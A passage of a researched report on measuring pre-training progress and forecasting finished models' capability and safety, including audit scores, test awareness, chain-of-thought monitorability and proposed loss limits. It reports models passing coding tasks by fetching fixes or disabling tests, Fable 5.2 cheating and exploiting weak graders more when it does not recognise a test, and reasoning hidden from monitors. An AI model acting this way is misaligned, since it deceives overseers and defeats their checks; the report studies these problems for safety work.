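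Finished models also help a team decide whether to pre-train at all. Hugging Face advises teams to spend a few days building on a good open model first. If prompting, tools or post-training can make that model meet the team's goal, the team doesn't need to pre-train its own.

### Late, saturated and hard to attribute

Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took 56 days, 47 of which went to producing the base model. A laboratory that waited for final scores would discover a bad data mixture only after using most of its compute. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, a post about a competition to design better early evaluations, says that choices made in the first few hundred billion tokens have an outsized effect on the final model. But most scientific benchmarks can't distinguish models that early, so running the final tests sooner doesn't solve the problem.

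A final score also reflects the combined effect of many decisions. Ten yes-or-no choices about data and design allow 1,024 combinations, and one run tests only one of them. Training more often helps, and Hugging Face considers speed of iteration the main thing that sets successful teams apart, recommending a new model every two or three months. At that pace, a team would still get only four to six final results a year, while SmolLM3 alone involved more than 100 trial runs.

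Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that good models all score near the maximum. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 scored 83.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 801-30B scored 73.2%. After the same SFT, 801-30B scored 98.4%, which *No Second Run* reports as the joint highest result among the models compared. A perfect model could beat that by only 1.6 points. Pachocki prefers loss to ordinary benchmarks partly to avoid saturation.

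A final score mixes the effects of pre-training and post-training, which is the most serious problem with using it to make pre-training decisions. These are invented scores for two base models and two post-training recipes.

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 60 | 70 |
| New base model | 62 | 73 |

A laboratory that changes both its base model and its post-training recipe sees its score rise from 60 to 73 and may credit the gain to pre-training, although the new base model accounts for only 2 or 3 of the 13 points. The laboratory has to apply the new recipe to the old base model to find this out. Post-training took 9 days for Olmo 3, so this test costs much less than another pre-training run. Outsiders can't make the comparison unless the developer releases its base models.

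The line between pre-training and post-training has also become less clear. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 were both mid-trained on reasoning traces and instructions, material that once belonged to post-training. A base model from such a run has already started to learn the tasks the finished model is meant to do.

High scores on agent tasks may not reflect the ability they are meant to measure. While preparing training tasks from real software changes, the 801-30B team listed ways a model could pass without solving the problem. It could download the official fix, install a version of the program that already contained it, or disable the failing tests. *No Second Run* reports that the team added safeguards against such shortcuts when it tested its model on SWE-bench Verified. Without these safeguards, a laboratory could mistake skill at finding answers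 online for better programming.

### Practising for the test

If managers reward pre-training teams for benchmark scores, the teams have an incentive to add data that resembles the benchmarks. Copying the test questions into the training data is plainly wrong, but training on the same kind of question with different content is common and often useful. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, called this second practice "training on the test task" and measured its effect.

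They noted that in late 2023 developers began to describe several ways of giving models practice for the test. The makers of Qwen and of an early OLMo model included instruction data in pre-training. The StableLM 2 team rewrote some of its data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures by testing trial models on benchmarks, which can have the same effect even if no test questions are added. Many of the proxy experiments described earlier choose data in this way, so they can also favour data that gives the model practice for the test.

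Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collected 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K:

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pre-training compute, r is the score from guessing, and cₑ is the point on the compute scale where models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

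The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. As a check, they also fine-tuned one copy of each older model for a single pass and compared the copies with the originals. The table gives each group's lead in percentage points.

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
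|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after identical fine-tuning of all models | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after identical fine-tuning of all models | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Practice alone could therefore produce a lead like that of the newer models, and their lead disappeared when all models got the same practice. Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead in the cloze format, but they had a large lead when the same questions came with a list of answer options, as in MMLU. If they had memorised the questions, they would probably have led in both formats.

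This kind of advantage disappears once every candidate has had SFT, though practice at multiple-choice questions still benefits someone who uses the base model directly. The result doesn't show that later progress in pre-training is an illusion, because the models date from before 2025 and such practice can't explain why OpenAI's loss on its own code fell so quickly in 2026.

The study of 61 models later extended this remedy to 24 benchmarks. Developers have become open about the practice. *No Second Run* reports that question-and-answer data made up 10% of 801-30B's training text in the main part of pre-training, after the first 7 trillion tokens, and 32% in the next stage.

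### Higher scores with less room to improve

*No Second Run* warns against adding SFT data too early and losing variety in the outputs, two shortcuts that "borrow against post-training" in different ways. Adding SFT data early produces gains that post-training would have supplied anyway, so a forecast for the finished model will be too high if it includes the usual gain from SFT on top of them.

To illustrate the harm from lost variety, suppose each problem on a test can be solved by exactly one of two approaches. The first works on 60% of the problems and the second on the other 40%. One base model picks between them at random, and another always uses the first.

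| | Varied model | Uniform model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on one attempt | 50% | 60% |
| Solved at least once in 16 attempts | nearly 100% | 60% |
| Groups of 16 that RL can learn from | nearly 100% | 0% |

The uniform model scores 10 points higher on the benchmark, but its attempts at any problem either all succeed or all fail, so RL can't improve it. RL could teach the varied model which method suits each problem and bring its score close to perfect. Real models are rarely this uniform, but a pre-training team that optimises only the score on one attempt has a reason to make its models more uniform.

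### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, have entered the training data. If a model has memorised 5% of a test's questions and can solve 60% of the rest, it scores 62% instead of 60%. A two-point difference is enough to change the order of many candidates, especially if their data sources contain different amounts of leaked text.

Developers usually check for leaked test questions by searching the training text for strings that also appear in the test. The 801-30B team removed training text that shared a run of eight tokens or words with SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and *No Second Run* argues that leakage is therefore an unlikely reason for the model's high score on it. This search makes verbatim copies unlikely, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrased questions and data sets derived from a benchmark can escape string matching.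 Checking for those takes more work. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

Outsiders can't repeat these checks without the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between training and test data. This weakens the claim that final scores allow fair comparison between laboratories, although private or newly written tests avoid much of the problem.

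### Predictive evaluations can mislead in the same ways

A laboratory that stops optimizing for final scores may instead optimize for the evaluations it uses to predict them. *BAITBENCH* counts repeated use of the same held-out test as a form of leakage, because the scores give the developer information about the test even if none of its questions enter the training data.

A team that tries 100 changes with no real effect will adopt about 16 of them if its measured gains have a standard error of 0.5 points and it adopts every change that seems to gain more than that. The measured gains of the adopted changes will add up to about 12 points. The team can detect this false improvement by comparing the final recipe with the original baseline in new runs and on tests it hasn't used, such as the four that Olmo 3's developers held out.

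Automated research may make the problem worse, since AI agents can try many more changes than people can. *No Second Run* cites evidence that self-improvement loops overfit even clearly defined benchmarks, and predicts that post-training headroom, a much vaguer target, will offer more ways to score well without achieving the goal. A team that optimised its results on one small SFT trial, for example, would eventually add data resembling that trial's examples.

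Loss can also change while the finished model stays equally good. Kaplan made this point in December 2026 in an argument about limits on AI development, under which a company might want its loss to look worse. 机器之心 lists four of the examples:

- The developer can change how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training. Loss drops as the rate falls, so a model whose rate is still fairly high has a worse loss, but later training can make up the difference.
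- It can add auxiliary losses, which are further objectives besides predicting the next token. These take up part of the model's capacity or pull its parameters in other directions.
- It can train the model by text diffusion, in which the model restores corrupted text instead of predicting one token after another. Ordinary loss then measures a task that the model did not practise.
- It can let the format of the held-out text drift away from that of the training data. The model then loses probability on unfamiliar formatting, even if it understands the content as well as before.

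凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises the argument that making a model's pre-training loss look worse does a company almost no harm, because neither customers nor staff use the loss directly. Making a finished model's scores look worse is harder, because the company has to offer a worse product or misreport the results, and an auditor is more likely to notice.

Even a team that only wants the best model can be misled by loss. It may reject a good design because an auxiliary loss raised the measured loss, or prefer a design only because its learning rate had decayed further when it was tested. Loss comparisons are reliable only if the candidates share the same objective, learning-rate schedule and test text format.

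Predictors also go out of date. A formula that forecast GSM8K scores from compute, fitted to the older models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied, would have put the newer ones about 19 points too low on average. If all the models had first received the same fine-tuning, the error would have been about half a point. A forecast can therefore stay accurate for longer if it removes the effect of training practices that are likely to change, such as adding training data that resembles the test.

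These evaluations take compute and staff time, and many trials lead to no change. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists three trials that added reformatted text from Wikipedia, arXiv and StackExchange in the last phase of training. None brought a major improvement over the control. Publishing such results at least saves other teams from repeating them.

### The 801-30B pilots

The team behind 801-30B used full-size pilot runs to find faults and did not try to extrapolate the pilots' scores. *No Second Run* gives the average score on the same 22 benchmarks at the points where the two pilots stopped.

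| Run | After 1 trillion tokens | After 3 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot | 47.78 | stopped |
| Second pilot | 51.96 | 56.48 |
| Main run | 56.83 | 59.94 |

The main run scored slightly higher after 1 trillion tokens than the second pilot did after 3 trillion. But its lead at equal training length shrank from 4.9 points to 3.5, so a team that expected the early lead to hold would probably have overestimated the final one. The scores also can't show which change helped, because the team revised the data, settings and software together. The main run included new question-and-answer data, so some of its lead may come from training on questions like those in the tests. Giving checkpoints of all three runs the same short SFT would help separate this effect from other improvements.

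The report gives several reasons for not relying on small runs and scaling laws. Minor choices in fitting a curve can change its exponent, and small differences at the fitted sizes become large at trillions of tokens. For example, if the reducible part of the loss is 0.30 at the target, an exponent of 0.052 instead of 0.050 changes the predicted loss by about 0.005 over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, which is as large as the gap between many candidates. Extrapolating from small models also requires that only scale changes, while this team was still changing nearly everything. A small study that covered the interactions between architecture, settings, software and data would have cost as much as the run it was meant to protect.

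These objections are strongest while the training recipe is still changing. Marin's accurate forecasts came from ladders with one fixed recipe, and the OLMo 2 ladder used only about 1% of its targets' compute. The two 801-30B pilots processed 4 trillion tokens, about a third as many as the main run. That is a lot of training for a forecast, but the pilots revealed faults that might never have appeared in small models.

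One such fault was in how the model divided tokens among its experts, the many subnetworks in each layer. A router sends each token to only a few of them. If it overuses some experts, the others learn little, so developers add a penalty for uneven use. In the first pilot, a strong penalty may have made the load too even for the experts to specialise. In the second, two layers became severely unbalanced while the average over all layers looked normal. The team weakened the penalty, lowered the learning rate and changed the router's optimiser. After 3 trillion tokens, imbalance in the worst-affected layer measured about 5 in the main run, compared with over 14 in the pilot.

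*No Second Run* suggests that this measure can warn of trouble before benchmark scores do. In the main run, imbalance in the same layer rose sharply from about 2.2 to 6 trillion tokens, and the base model's scores flattened towards the end of that period. However, the team's SFT trials showed that the model was still improving between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens. The measure may therefore have warned of a plateau that mattered little for the finished model.

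The team also read the pilot models' outputs. When asked to recommend a dinner, a pilot model switched to a quiz about whether a sentence made sense. When given only the word "deepseek", it produced something that looked like a secret access key, followed by endless copies of a configuration file. AI agents searched 1,053 data subsets and traced such outputs to poorly cleaned code files and repetitive synthetic text. These faults might have lowered a benchmark average slightly, but the average would not have shown the team what to fix.

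The team used benchmark scores, training loss and internal measurements to choose an optimiser. It trained four versions for 604 billion tokens each. Replacing the standard AdamW optimiser with the newer Muon for the experts and attention layers raised the average score from 45.60 to 48.28 and lowered the training loss from 1.768 to 1.737. Two ways of balancing the experts scored 48.28 and 48.52, too close to separate with one run each. The team chose the lower-scoring one because its internal measurements were more stable.

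### Other laboratories' routines

Hugging Face starts from a proven model design and tests each change before adopting it. A change passes if it improves the abilities the team cares about, or if it brings another benefit, such as speed or stability, without doing unacceptable harm. The team then adds it to the baseline and tests the next change against that. Testing every combination would take too many training runs, but a team with enough compute can remove each change from the final recipe in turn to see whether it still helps.

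Judging pre-training only by benchmark scores can miss important benefits. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) describes intra-document masking, which prevents the model from using one document to predict another when both are in the same training sequence. It had little effect on tests with short texts, but the team considered it crucial for fast and stable training on long ones. The team might have left it out if they had relied only on short benchmark trials.

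Teams that rely on small trials can also reject something that would help a larger model. Hugging Face gives arXiv papers as an example of data that seems excellent but can make models worse, particularly small ones. A team building a large model should therefore be careful about excluding such data because of results from a small proxy. For SmolLM3, the company reduced this risk by testing data mixtures at the final model size. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the main run processed 11.2 trillion tokens in 24 days on 384 GPUs. At that speed, a trial on 100 billion tokens takes about 2,000 GPU-hours, or $4,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

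Olmo 3 could choose its mid-training mixture using scores closer to the final ones, because mid-training used less than 2% as many tokens as the main run. Trying several mixtures on a nearly finished model therefore took little compute by comparison. Each candidate also got a brief round of SFT, so a mixture could not win just because it taught the test format early.

A laboratory can generally use measurements closer to the final scores as the remaining stages get shorter and cheaper. The table gives a reasonable measurement for each decision, with costs from the projects described so far.

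| Decision | Measurement | Example of cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | Bits per byte on small proxies, then trials at or near full size | At least $20 for a proxy with 150 million parameters, $4,000 for a SmolLM3 trial | The best mixture changes with scale or when text repeats |
| Architecture and optimiser | Loss on the same data and schedule, plus internal measurements | A day and a half on eight GPUs for a model with 1 billion parameters | A different objective or schedule makes the losses incomparable |
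| Whether to launch | Forecast from a ladder if the recipe is fixed, full-size pilot if it is not | About 1% of the targets' compute for the OLMo 2 ladder, a third of the main run's tokens for the 801-30B pilots | The recipe changes after the forecast |
| Whether to continue | Loss against its forecast, and short SFT on checkpoints | About 0.05% of the pre-training tokens for each pass of SFT | Base scores suggest a plateau that SFT would disprove |
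| Mid-training mixture | Benchmarks after the same short SFT, and pass@k | 100 billion tokens for each full-length Olmo 3 candidate | The SFT data happen to suit one candidate |
| Starting point for RL | Pass@k, then RL runs long enough to fit a curve | More than 1,500 GPU-hours for each RL run | Short runs favour models that improve quickly and then stop |
| Whether the whole project succeeded | Final scores on new or private tests, with the old base model as a control | The full run, plus post-training of the old base model | Contamination, saturation, and credit given to the wrong stage |

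## Can these measurements forecast safety or serve as a limit on development?

A laboratory would like to know early whether a finished model will be safe as well as capable. Developers do most of their deliberate safety work in post-training, where they teach a model to be honest, refuse dangerous requests and stay within its instructions. Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, such as deceiving a user or cheating on a task. If the base model affects how well post-training prevents such behaviour, a laboratory could try to forecast misalignment as it forecasts a benchmark score.

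### Do stronger base models end up better behaved?

Anthropic compared four Claude models that entered post-training at about the same time. It ran an automated audit on each, in which software places the model in many situations and another model rates its behaviour. These are the scores that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's post of December 2026, ordered from the smallest base model to the largest. Lower scores are better.

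| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan attributes this to stronger base models generalising better from alignment training, which he says several generations of Claude have shown. If size had no effect, four scores would fall in this order only one time in 24. But the models differ in size, so the result does little to help choose between two candidates of the same size.

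Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also scored highest for test awareness, the ability to recognise an evaluation. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives figures for the related model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity and found that, in 43% of the audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

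A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the first line of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding that line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. After a couple of days of work, peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and has improved mainly at avoiding recognisable traps.

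Test awareness could even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A cheats on 25% of tasks and never recognises a test. Model B cheats on 30% of tasks, except those it recognises as tests, where it cheats on only 5%. If B recognises half of the tests in an audit, the audit would find cheating rates of 25% for A and 17.5% for B, although B cheats more in real use. A laboratory that validated a measurement of base models against such audits might mistake a good predictor of test awareness for a predictor of safety.

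For the four Claude models, this doubt applies most to the last step, to Fable 5.2. Without that model, the score still falls from 3.19 to 2.79, but Opus 5.5 also recognises many tests.

### Reasoning that a monitor cannot read

Developers also supervise models by reading their chains of thought. A monitor, usually another model, searches this written reasoning for signs of cheating or deception. It can only find what the model writes down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, cited evidence that language models could do complex, multi-step reasoning only by writing it out, but warned that this safeguard might not last. Developers were planning to use much more RL that rewards only the final result, and such training does nothing to keep a model's reasoning legible.

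In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how each stage of training at OpenAI affects two abilities that make models harder to monitor. These are solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the written reasoning contains when asked to. Models got better at solving problems without written reasoning as the base model's loss fell, and also with some changes in architecture. RL and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor will work, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

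A laboratory can therefore use pre-training loss to forecast one of these abilities but needs evidence from post-training to forecast the other. The second ability, control over the chain of thought, has also changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little of this control. Later that year, Claude Mythos 5.1 showed more of it than earlier Claude models, according to 机器之心, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat less legible.

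draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that base models' losses correlate strongly with what the fine-tuned models can do without written reasoning. The post asks all leading laboratories to publish this relation for their own models, as OpenAI has done. It expresses the ability as a time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Such a curve would be a useful forecast, but a new architecture could shift it. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a design that passes its internal state through the same layers several times, and draganover argues that such designs can further increase unwritten reasoning.

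A laboratory planning a run with a much lower loss should therefore not rely on written reasoning as its main safeguard. Before the model is finished, the laboratory can test which problems its checkpoints solve without written reasoning and prepare monitors that examine actions or internal activity.

Post-training can also make written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that encourages a chain of thought to retain as much information as possible about the model's output. The researchers first degraded models' written reasoning, for example by training them to compress it or by penalising what a monitor could detect. Their method then restored much of the lost monitorability. It also helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks when applied to models whose reasoning had not been degraded. Monitorability, like a benchmark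 score, therefore depends on what the laboratory does after pre-training, and forecasting from loss alone means assuming that post-training stays the same.

### Does pre-training data affect later alignment?

The Claude models differed in size and in many other ways, so comparing them can't show what caused the difference in their scores. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on one possible cause, the text about AI in the training data. If most of that text describes AI systems that deceive people or seek power, a model prompted to act as an AI assistant may imitate them.

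They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. The first model used unfiltered data. For the second, a filter that flagged about 9% of the pre-training data removed most discussion of AI. The third and fourth used unfiltered data plus invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, which made up about 1% of the text. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in the third model's data and well in the fourth's. Each training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $40,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

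The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, a model designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The researchers asked every question in eight formats and put the two actions in both orders, so that a preference for the first option would not affect the result. They based the invented documents on 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources. No documents covered the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

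| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to situations the documents did not describe. Adding bad examples did little harm, and that harm did not carry over to such situations.

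All four models then received the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference tuning on 270,000 pairs of answers. Both stages included safety examples. Afterwards, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions and the model with good examples on 9%. Post-training had narrowed the gap between them from 36 points to 25, so about 70% of it remained. The comparison is approximate because the base models had a simpler prompt.

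However, the base scores did not fully predict the models' ranking after post-training. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it did better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on examples of bad behaviour can make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. A laboratory that rejected data because they raised misalignment in the base model might therefore reject the better starting point. OctoThinker's long solutions similarly lowered the base score but raised the score after RL.

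Adding the good examples only in the last 10% of base-model training captured most of the benefit, so a laboratory can test several versions on one nearly finished model without repeating pre-training. The average score on seven ability benchmarks fell by at most 4 points. The researchers consider this drop minimal, but many of the candidates that laboratories compare differ by less.

The experiment is only a limited forecast of how an agent will behave. Choosing between two described actions is much easier than acting well over a long task. The published error bars show variation across prompt wordings, but not across repeated training runs. The post-training also left out RL on task success, which Anthropic considers the source of much of the danger.

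*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses that stage. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which pressures during RL make a trait more or less common. Such measurements, combined with tests of the base model, might eventually show how an undesirable trait will spread during an RL run.

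### The proposal for common limits

A lower loss indicates a stronger base model, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants to use this measure to slow development. He proposes that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and stay above them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. For example, laboratories might agree not to train a model with a loss below 0.70 on a shared text until their monitors could catch a stated share of planted misbehaviour.

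机器之心 lists his reasons for choosing loss. Loss summarises broad ability in one number and saturates less easily than a benchmark. It can give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A laboratory can also measure it before RL, which may itself be risky.

Both companies think loss is a better basis for a limit than training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which most Claude models released in 2026 did not reach. Kaplan expects that even a developer with no limit on its pace of research might stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold in a single run. Since June, Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the threshold to 10²⁵.

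In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project list four difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Losses are hard to compare across laboratories, don't correspond to particular dangerous abilities, and leave out progress after pre-training. Nobody knows the lowest loss that a model could reach either, so it is hard to judge how much improvement remains below a proposed limit. Larsen and colleagues think the comparison problem is easy to solve if a third party assembles one data set for everyone.

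### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomes the publication of OpenAI's figures and shares the aim of avoiding AI that improves itself without human oversight. He has three objections to basing a limit on loss.

This measurement is easy to game. It also misses the capability that reinforcement learning adds, so a limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's text would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

The last objection is that a limit on pre-training alone could make development more dangerous. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects developers would use smaller, cheaper base models and apply much heavier RL, or even move next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the limit would not count it. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, which are automatically scored tasks. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can amplify misaligned behaviour and a tendency to pursue the score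 for its own sake. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

The four audit scores support this argument only indirectly. Models with larger bases behaved better, but the audits did not compare equally capable models that had been trained differently. A direct test would take a strong base model with little RL and a weaker one with enough RL to match its capability score, then audit both. The objection is also weaker if laboratories already use as much RL as helps, because a limit on loss would then change their training less than Kaplan fears.

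Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three kinds of measurement:

- the overall ability of the model after all training, for example on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- its ability to evade monitoring, in tests designed for that purpose
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved in it

Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this arrangement. After training a new frontier model, a lab would also wait a number of days before using it for research into more capable AI, to leave time for evaluation.

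### How far the two sides disagree

METR's researchers treat loss as useful but not sufficient. Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, doubted that it was exactly the right measure but preferred it to compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. In METR's analysis of OpenAI's record, Cotra and Denain found that improvement in loss had sped up but found no matching speedup in the capability index, so a limit on one does not set a limit on the other.

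The best objection to Pachocki's proposal is the case of GPT-4.5 and o3, where loss stopped tracking ability because of ordinary post-training, not cheating. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone could plausibly turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still stronger systems without exceeding the limit.

They support the limit anyway, arguing that an incomplete rule can still slow progress and that others can add to it later. They worry more about gaming. In their deliberately crude example, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing one, yet it could be extremely capable. To catch subtler tricks, auditors would need to read the training code and data and briefly train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Pachocki does not name anyone to do this in his post.

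The evidence on unwritten reasoning gives Pachocki's side a stronger argument. If a lower loss lets models do more reasoning that no monitor can read, limiting loss directly protects a safeguard that developers still use. Kaplan accepts the trend but replies that monitoring models can also become stronger, and he judges unrestricted RL the greater risk. A stronger monitor may detect more in a model's actions, but it still can't read reasoning the model never wrote. Loss also has an advantage over audits of finished models, because a base model's loss on held-out code does not depend on whether the finished model recognises a test.

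Pachocki's text already allows for "other measurements" and Kaplan would keep loss, so they disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss. Neither post settles the numbers at which a laboratory would have to stop.

Any limit on results also leaves laboratories free to keep improving their methods. Suppose a laboratory holds its loss at 0.76 for a year while its researchers find improvements that would bring it to 0.66. When the limit ends, a single training run could use them all. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and note that someone could also steal or leak the unused methods. They still think the delay is worthwhile unless the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would prefer a limit that also covered research into better pre-training methods.

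*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the compute used for research rather than the loss of the resulting model. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and the share spent on research into more capable AI would be capped. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI ever faster. Such a rule does not require knowing which abilities appear at which loss, but it too would leave an overhang, because a company could later move the compute back to that research.
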